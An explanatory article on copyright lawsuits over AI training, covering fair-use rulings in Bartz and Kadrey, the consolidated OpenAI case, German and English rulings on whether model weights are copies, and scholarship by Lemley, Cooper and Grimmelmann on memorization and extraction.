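The public still can't see much of the plaintiffs' evidence. The brief from the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs has a section headed "The In-Suit LLMs Reproduce Plaintiffs' Copyrighted Material to End Users", but almost all of it is redacted. The news publishers are holding back their claims about ChatGPT's output until the court rules on their motion, which was still pending in September. For now, they are pressing such claims only against Microsoft.

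The 20 million conversations come from the consumer version of ChatGPT, so they also exclude use through the API, which Ahmed and colleagues used. The Times says OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs, so it may no longer be possible to find out how often API customers received copied text during that period.

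## What does the finding change in the US copyright lawsuits?

AI companies rarely deny in court that they copied books to train their models. Meta, for instance, did not dispute that its copying would infringe copyright unless a defence applied. The companies rely on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The success of that defence depends partly on whether the finished model reproduces the copied text for users.

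In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this defence for training on books. Judge William Alsup ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the main decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Neither judge had evidence that users could get more than a few dozen words of the plaintiffs' books from a model. The Stanford and Yale study, released in January 2026, provides much stronger evidence of copied output, but none of that evidence involves the plaintiffs' books or Meta's models.

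### Why copied output matters for fair use

The Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together. The defendant has to prove that the use was fair.

| Factor | *Bartz*, on training | *Kadrey* | How copied output could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | The output serves the same purpose as the book |
| Nature of the copyrighted work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | It makes little difference |
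| Amount used | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | The public gets more of the book |
| Effect on the book's market | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Some people might use the output instead of buying the book |

The first factor depends mostly on whether the use is *transformative*, meaning that it adds something new, with a different purpose, instead of replacing the original. Google Books is a standard example. Google copied whole books without permission to let people search them, but it showed only short snippets. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use.

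AI companies make a similar argument about training. A trade group that supports OpenAI told the New York court that the works are "not copied to be consumed or distributed", according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). People buy a novel to read it, while a developer uses it to build a tool that can translate a letter or write software. The argument is harder to make about a model that outputs the novel, because people can read the output as they would the book.

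But copied output wouldn't necessarily defeat the argument that training is transformative. Chhabria wrote that "transformativeness isn't an on-off switch". In his view, even training a model specifically to produce substitutes for its training books would probably be somewhat transformative. Training a general-purpose model that sometimes reproduces a novel would presumably be more transformative.

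Copied output also affects the third factor. Both judges cared less about how much of each book the company had copied than about how much of it the public could read. Anthropic and Meta had copied whole books, but the judges thought this reasonable because so little of the text reached the public.

A judge can also treat training and output as separate uses and find only one of them fair. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, drew a similar distinction in the New York case. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

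If a company's service gave someone a substantial part of a book, its author could claim that the output itself infringed copyright. The author could also use copied output as evidence that training on the book wasn't fair use. This second claim is more ambitious because it would make the company liable for copying the book to train its model, even if no customer had ever asked for it.

### What Alsup decided in Bartz

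Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic over nine books. Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each of the company's uses of books. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He also held that Anthropic could fairly scan print books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. He ruled that keeping more than seven million pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use.

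The authors argued that Claude's models contained compressed copies of their books. Alsup accepted this for his ruling because Anthropic had asked him to decide without a trial, which required him to resolve doubts about the evidence in the authors' favour. He assumed that the models had memorized their training books almost verbatim and could have reproduced them on request, but he still found that the training was fair use.

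Alsup's reason was that the text had not reached the public. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had placed software between its models and its users "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users", and compared this to Google's limits on snippets. He relied on the absence of copied output under three of the four fair use factors. His order describes no test of the filtering software, which is understandable because the authors had not claimed that it failed.

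Alsup made clear that copied output could change the result. He wrote that if users had received infringing text, the authors "would have a different case", and that they remained free to bring one later.

Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but sent the claim over its pirated library to trial. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion before the trial. Because the settlement was over pirated copies, it doesn't show how a court would value training on books or memorizing their text. It also meant that no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

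### What Chhabria decided in Kadrey

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and Richard Kadrey, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he expected training without permission to be illegal in many circumstances. He wrote that Meta had won because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". His ruling applies only to those thirteen authors.

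He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- The model could reproduce the book, so that people read the output instead.
- The author could lose the fee that a developer would have paid for a licence.
- The model could help people produce a flood of new books that compete with the author's, even if none of them copies it. Chhabria called this market dilution.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' argument about lost licensing fees as a matter of law, because an author has no right to charge for a transformative use. He thought the market dilution argument would often succeed, but the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

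The claim about reproduction failed on the facts. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models regurgitate their training text and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert used the Llama model that regurgitated most readily and got 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests, but conceded that no Llama model would reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

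Chhabria partly credited Meta's "mitigations", extra training meant to stop the models from outputting copyrighted text. He may have overestimated their effect, because the 200-book study found only a trace of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* even in Llama models without that training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of J.K. Rowling's first *Harry Potter* book, so Chhabria would probably have seen evidence of much more memorization if she had been one of the plaintiffs.

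The two judges disagreed about market dilution. Alsup compared the argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition for authors. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with a language model can produce countless books. If Chhabria is right, authors can defeat the fair use defence without showing that a model copied any of their sentences.

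The reproduction and dilution arguments would also tend to help different authors. Models are most likely to reproduce famous books, but Chhabria thought dilution would harm those books least. One of his examples was *The Catcher in the Rye*, 10.1% of which Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He expected dilution to do more damage to lesser-known writers, whose books the models have probably memorized much less.

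### What the study does and does not disturb

A later experiment can't reopen either ruling, because each judge decided on the evidence the parties presented. But neither ruling binds other courts, so the study could affect whether another judge follows the same reasoning.

The study does not change Alsup's view of memorization, because he had already assumed that Claude's models could reproduce their training books. Ahmed and colleagues showed less than he assumed, extracting less than 1% of *The Da Vinci Code* and *Catch-22* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

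The study contradicts Alsup's description of the filters, at least as a general account of Anthropic's products. Within three months of his ruling, researchers using an ordinary paid service had extracted nearly all of *1984* and 70% of *The Hobbit* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another judge would need better evidence than Alsup had to assume that Anthropic's software keeps copied text from users.

Anthropic could reasonably point out that the researchers had to jailbreak the model and that they used the API, while Alsup was describing the public Claude service. They also tested none of the nine books in *Bartz*, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have obtained text from those books.

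The finding affects *Kadrey* even less. The January study tested no Meta model and none of the thirteen authors' books. It is relevant to other companies that might cite Chhabria's figure of 50 words and punctuation marks as typical. Some near-exact passages in the study ran to thousands of words, so the figure is clearly not typical of popular novels.

Chhabria also compared Llama with Google Books, whose users could see up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets. In a footnote, he repeated the appeals court's warning that a "coherent block" of that size "would raise a very different question". Seven runs in the January study recovered more than 16% of a book still under copyright. Five used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one used Gemini 2.5 Pro and one used Grok 3.

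The longest single near-exact passage from those books was about 11%, short of 16%. But where a model output almost all of a book, the passages came out in order with little missing between them, so a court could well treat them as one block. A smaller share might also be enough, because Chhabria noted that even a short extract can matter if it is "the heart of" the work.

The finding's most practical effect may be on whether a case reaches a jury. Meta won without a trial because it presented evidence that its models had not harmed book sales, and the authors suing it offered almost no evidence to the contrary. An author who can show that a model recites long passages of their own book would have some evidence to offer in response. The results for *Harry Potter* would be much less useful to the author of an obscure novel. They may also be a poor basis for a class action on behalf of all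 authors, since the amount of memorized text varies so much from book to book.

### The New York case

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. A dozen similar lawsuits were combined in his court in April 2025 as *In re OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). They include the suits that the Authors Guild filed in September 2023 and the New York Times filed in December 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial.

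On 6 November Stein accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs from outside groups and individuals. The News/Media Alliance, the Association of American Publishers and the economist Joseph Stiglitz are among those backing the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the investment firm Khosla Ventures back OpenAI and Microsoft. The US government has told the court that it considers AI training fair use, according to Rijo. OpenAI's page about the litigation lists two orders in 2026 that narrowed the claims, but Stein does not appear to have ruled on fair use by early December.

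By then he also had the first US appeals court decision on whether AI training can be fair use. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had developed a legal search tool using Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions.

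The Ross decision shows that a company can lose even if its product doesn't show users any copied text. One of the questions before the court described Ross's tool as producing "only non-infringing outputs", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A chatbot developer whose filters blocked all copied text might still lose if its training harmed the market in another way.

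But the facts were very different from those in the chatbot cases. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that Ross's AI did not generate text, that the headnotes involved little creativity, and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). New York is also in a different circuit, so Stein doesn't have to follow the decision.

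### Two views of what output should count

The law professor Matthew Sag and the Copyright Alliance, an organization of creators, have given Judge Stein nearly opposite advice. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) formally supports neither side, but OpenAI included it among 20 briefs that it quoted as favouring fair use. Sag argues that copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and causes no market harm significant enough to outweigh this. A judge would therefore look mainly at what the finished model outputs, which Sag says should be measured "under realistic conditions".

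Under that test, logs of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which show very low rates of copying, would be much better evidence than an extraction experiment, and 95.8% recall after a jailbreak would matter little.

The Copyright Alliance argues that training is not transformative, and that being transformative wouldn't be enough to make it fair use. It relies on the market for training licences and on the companies' use of pirated books, and it tells Stein that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are poor guides. None of its main headings concerns memorized text. If unlicensed training is itself unlawful, authors don't need to show that a model reproduced any of their text.

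The Alliance's approach would protect many more authors, including those whose books no model has memorized. But to adopt it, Stein would have to reject Alsup and Chhabria's shared view that training is highly transformative. Sag's approach fits their reasoning better. Its weak point is that Stein would have to decide which uses are realistic.

### Is extraction an abnormal use?

AI companies say that ordinary customers don't try to extract books. OpenAI made this argument about the New York Times' prompts. It is somewhat persuasive for the January runs that needed a jailbreak, because it would be odd to judge a product's purpose by what happens after someone has tried thousands of times to defeat its safeguards.

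The argument is much weaker for Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed no jailbreak. A developer can hardly accuse users of defeating a model's refusals if the model complied with the first request. These runs were still unusual, though, because few customers would send dozens or hundreds of requests to continue a novel.

Companies also cite adversarial tests as evidence when the tests extract little text. Meta's expert tried to make Llama reproduce the authors' books, and Chhabria relied on how little text the expert obtained. OpenAI has likewise told Stein that its expert obtained little text with adversarial prompts. If these results are good evidence for a company, successful extraction should count against it.

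The companies also argue that nobody would extract a book they could buy for less. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did cost far more than a paperback. The run with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than a paperback, but only after the researchers had paid to find the right settings, and the extracted text was missing about a quarter of the book.

Cost matters most for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. A slow and expensive way to get an incomplete novel will not replace many sales, particularly when pirated copies are free. Chhabria noted that courts must also consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread, but that seems unlikely while extraction remains so inconvenient.

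The price of extracting a book matters much less to whether a particular output infringes copyright. A person who photocopies an entire novel doesn't escape liability just because the paperback would have been cheaper. The cost argument is also weak for short works, because a model can output a song lyric or a news article in one answer, for a fraction of a cent or for free.

Critics of the companies also reply that nobody can extract a book unless the model has memorized it. The control experiments support this, but it doesn't rebut the companies' legal argument. Alsup accepted that Anthropic's models had memorized books and still ruled that training was fair use. Memorization without copied output would help an author much more if a court decided that the weights themselves are an unlawful copy, which is a separate question.

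### Has anyone used the study in court?

There is little sign so far that lawyers are relying on the January study. It does not appear in Sag's list of authorities or the Copyright Alliance's. Sag's list does include a version of the 200-book study dated 20 July 2026, which Sag cites in the section on realistic conditions.

The plaintiffs in *In re OpenAI* also have limited need for the finding. Their case concerns models older than GPT-4.1, and their experts have already tested OpenAI's models on the works in dispute. Those test results are more relevant to their claims than outside researchers' experiment with *The Hobbit*.

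The study might be more useful against Google and xAI, whose models needed no jailbreak. Publishers allege in a class action that Google trained Gemini on works they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). No court had ruled on those claims by July 2026. Two publishers and a group of authors have filed three suits accusing the companies behind Grok of pirating books for training (Law360, *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*).

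These allegations are mainly about where the companies got the books, and extraction is poor evidence of that. Company records are much better evidence. In *Bartz*, they showed that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3 knowing it was pirated.

The study could matter more if the plaintiffs also claimed that the models give users infringing text. If a court found that a company kept supplying such text after the researchers' warning in September 2025, the warning might help show that the infringement was wilful, which can increase damages.

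Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, as Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell did later. The January study tested no songs, so it could show only that an Anthropic model had memorized other copyrighted text and that its safeguards could fail. Publishers can get more direct evidence by testing Claude with their own lyrics, which are short enough to appear in full in a single answer.

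## In law, is the model itself a copy of a book it has memorized?

A developer copies books to train a model, and the finished model may output copied text. The model's weights are also stored as a file, and if they encode most of a novel, that file might itself legally be a copy of the novel. Lemley and Cooper explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that courts paid little attention to this possibility until November 2025. That month, a German court and an English court reached opposite conclusions on it.

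### What depends on the answer

If the weights are a copy of a book, its author could sue over the model without showing that it had ever output any of the text. The developer could still argue fair use, and Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments that have worked for training would also work for the weights.

If the model is a copy of the book, each new copy of the model would be another copy of the book. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, although they presumably hold many copies of each model. Meta lets anyone download Llama 3.1 70B, from which researchers generated nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. Meta could therefore be distributing the book along with the weights, and a company that installed the model on its own server would be copying the book too. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to expose open-weight developers to larger damages, but they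 think a strict reading of the law would do so.

US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times's complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI requests the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. The Atlantic pointed out that a company that lost such a case might have to retrain its models from scratch on licensed material. Lemley and Cooper think judges would have good reasons to refuse to order destruction. A milder order to remove only the infringing book would be hard to carry out because machine unlearning is unreliable.

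### The Munich and London rulings

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that ChatGPT's output of the lyrics infringed copyright. It also ruled that the model itself contained a copy of them, because memorization creates a copy under EU copyright law.

EU law defines reproduction broadly. The directive quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Under that wording, it is hard to argue that lyrics fall outside the law because they are encoded in weights or because the model outputs them only some of the time.

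In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. According to a passage in the judgment that Lemley and Cooper quote, the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and any single image has only a limited effect on them.

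That is a fair description of most training images, but a model may still have memorized a particular one. Researchers had already extracted 109 training images from Stable Diffusion. The statement about direct storage would also be true of ChatGPT, whose weights contain no readable lyrics. If the English ruling means that a model must store a work directly to be a copy, it conflicts with the Munich ruling.

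Both rulings could still be right. Lemley and Cooper stress that the English court considered a different model, images instead of text, and different evidence. ChatGPT may have memorized the lyrics in the German case while Stable Diffusion had not memorized the pictures in the English one. The courts also applied different laws.

A second German ruling, issued by the same Munich court in July 2026, makes the disagreement harder to explain away. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose software generates music, over six songs. Suno lost on most points, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*. The court again found that memorization in the model was a reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court reasoned that the model must have copied the songs because people could get them back out. The court heard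 evidence from extraction research and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file.

The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The reasoning does seem to conflict, although the two models may have memorized different amounts. The Suno case suggests that the German approach extends beyond text, but it adds less weight than another court's ruling would, because the Munich judges were following their own court's earlier decision.

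The Suno ruling also shows why European rights holders want a model to count as a copy. The court listed training in the United States and memorization in the model in Germany as separate infringements. It had to establish that it could rule on the American training, and The Freelance reports that part of Getty's case failed on this kind of problem. A German court can more easily rule on a model offered in Germany, wherever the company trained it.

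OpenAI's case was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote their article. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Neither appeal appears to have been decided by early December.

### Has the EU's highest court answered the question?

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for all EU countries, and it now has its first case about generative AI. The Hungarian news website publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and a court in Budapest referred four questions to the EU court. Two are about training, including whether it falls under the publisher's exclusive right of reproduction or under an EU exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material).

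On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, recommended that the court decline to answer either training question. His reasons, given in the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), were that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the right the publisher relied on covers only "online use", which in his view doesn't include training.

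Szpunar discussed training anyway, including the status of the trained model, in case the court wanted his help. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

The part of the case he considers relevant is about text that Gemini fetches from the web when it answers a question. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the two risks he identified for Google: answers that let readers skip the original article, and scraping past a paywall. A chatbot can do either without memorizing anything.

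His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he gave it (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026). If they follow it, they will decide the case without saying whether a model can be a copy.

### How US law defines a copy

The US Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work "in copies". A copy is a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, directly or with a machine. To be fixed, the work must be stable enough for someone to do this "for a period of more than transitory duration".

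The definition also requires that the work be fixed "by or under the authority of the author". Taken literally, this means an unauthorized copy wouldn't be a copy, so nobody could infringe copyright by making one. Courts have ignored this. Lemley and Cooper mention it because it shows that a judge can't classify a language model from the wording alone.

Parts of the legal definition of a copy are easy to apply to a model. A computer's disk is a material object, and a film stored on it as ones and zeros is a copy even though nobody can watch the numbers. A model's weights also stay the same from one prompt to the next. It is harder to decide whether the weights hold the work itself or only a means of generating it.

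No US court has decided this. Some plaintiffs have argued that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, such as a translation) of everything in its training data. Judges have mostly rejected that argument, and in an early order in *Kadrey v. Meta* Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical". But that argument covered every book a model had trained on, while a claim based on memorization would cover only the books, or parts of books, that the weights encode.

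### Cooper and Grimmelmann's answer

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a copy as anything from which one can reconstruct enough of the work. In their example, someone transfers the film *Barbie* from a disc to a computer drive at a lower resolution and in a different file format, and the drive is still a copy of the film. By the same reasoning, a model that has memorized a novel is a copy of it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann think a model can contain a copy of a book even though it may give a different answer each time. A jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time still contains the record. Cooper and Grimmelmann require only that the probability of producing the text be high enough to rule out coincidence, since even random typing has a tiny chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*.

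This would make a model a copy of a lot of text. Even a 50-token passage that a model produces once in a thousand attempts appears far too often to be a coincidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this result because a copy isn't necessarily unlawful. They would rather courts excuse models under fair use than deny that the models are copies.

### Lemley and Cooper's answer

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to be stricter, treating a model as a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract. Cooper is an author of both articles, but the later one is mainly a forecast of what courts will do, and in it Lemley and Cooper accept that a model can memorize a book without legally being a copy of it.

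Much of their argument depends on how much a user has to supply to get the work out. For an ordinary computer file, the name is enough. Microsoft Word can also produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types the whole play, so nobody would say that Word contains it.

Video games are a closer analogy to language models. *No Man's Sky* generates each planet when a player arrives, using a fixed set of materials and some randomness. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that a planet doesn't exist in the game until someone reaches it. Similarly, a text that a model assembles only occasionally might not exist in the model until it is generated.

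They then apply this to three kinds of result from open-weight models:

- Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening, and does so every time with the same settings. A court would probably find a copy.
- The same model produced nothing close to the text of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained it on that book. There is no copy that current methods can detect.
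- Some works come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think that there is probably no copy in the legal sense, but they are less sure.

Their doubts about the last group are justified. Suppose that a prompt produces a copied passage once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 answers were not in the model beforehand, so it seems odd to say that the copied one was. But each of those other answers might have had a probability of only one in 100 million. The copied passage would then clearly differ from them, because it would be 100,000 times as likely as any one of them.

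The number of attempts needed to extract a passage also depends on how the software picks tokens. A passage that random sampling produces once in a thousand attempts can come out every time if the software always picks the top-ranked token. The weights are identical in both cases, so we can't tell what the weights contain from the number of attempts alone.

Other scholars reject the link between memorization and copying altogether. Adi Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system has to infer the image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model being tested generates the text itself. Like Haviv and colleagues, they would prefer a law that applied only to copies that reach people, but they don't think that is the law now.

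### The authors' interests

According to the article's disclosure note, Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and, in *Bartz*, Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper and Grimmelmann finished their essay before Cooper joined Microsoft. In it, they thank two people in Google DeepMind's legal department for extensive discussions.

These ties don't point to an obvious bias. The conclusion that Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* is bad for Meta, Lemley's former client. But AI companies would benefit from a test that excludes most books, and even more from the output-only rule that Lemley and Cooper would like. Both articles also make extraction research, Cooper's field, important evidence in court.

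### Applying the test to the January results

The 2025 run of Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is the easiest of the January results to classify. It needed no jailbreak, cost $2.44 and recovered about three quarters of the book. A court that adopted Lemley and Cooper's test would probably find that the model contains a copy of at least those parts, and copying part of a book can be enough to infringe. Google could point out that finding the right settings cost far more, but anyone repeating the successful run would not have to repeat the search.

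Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run on *1984*, also in 2025, is a harder case. It recovered 95.5% of the novel for about $113, but only after a jailbreak. Whether that was straightforward depends on whose effort is considered, because the process is far too much trouble for someone who wants to read Orwell but very little for a researcher or a company.

It is also unclear whether a court should count the effort needed to get past a refusal. Lemley and Cooper distinguish a model from the safeguards around it. That distinction works well for an output filter, but less well for a refusal, because the same weights produce both the refusal and the text of the novel. In a footnote, they list the January extractions, including those that needed a jailbreak, among other methods that fit the same general description as their *Harry Potter* example. This suggests they would treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as containing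 a copy of *1984*.

Anthropic might still have a defence. US courts excuse trivial (*de minimis*) copying, and have sometimes excused films that briefly showed a whole artwork in the background. Lemley and Cooper suggest that judges could treat a memorized book the same way if safeguards made it very hard to extract. They admit that this would extend the doctrine. The defence would also require evidence that the safeguards worked, and in this case they failed.

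Lemley and Cooper are confident about Llama partly because its result is repeatable. The January figures mostly come from single runs, so they don't show how often the same procedure would succeed. If it rarely succeeds, even *Harry Potter* and *1984* might belong with the works that can be extracted only after many attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each yielded only 0.1% of *Catch-22*, but even that score means that each model reproduced at least one passage of 100 or more matched words. A court might have to decide whether that passage alone was too trivial to infringe.

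Lemley and Cooper also expect better extraction methods to recover more text. Under their test, a model could therefore become a copy of *Catch-22* when somebody publishes a new technique, even though its weights haven't changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this odd result by relying on the Copyright Act's phrase "now known or later developed", which covers future methods. In their view, the model would have been a copy all along, but its developer might have had no way to know that at release.

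The amount of text a user must supply raises a similar problem. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *Beloved* only when researchers gave it long passages of the novel. Supplying several hundred words to get the next 50 tokens takes much more than naming a file but much less than typing the whole novel into Word. Lemley and Cooper don't set a limit, and they concede that their answer, "it depends on the model and the work", isn't very satisfying.
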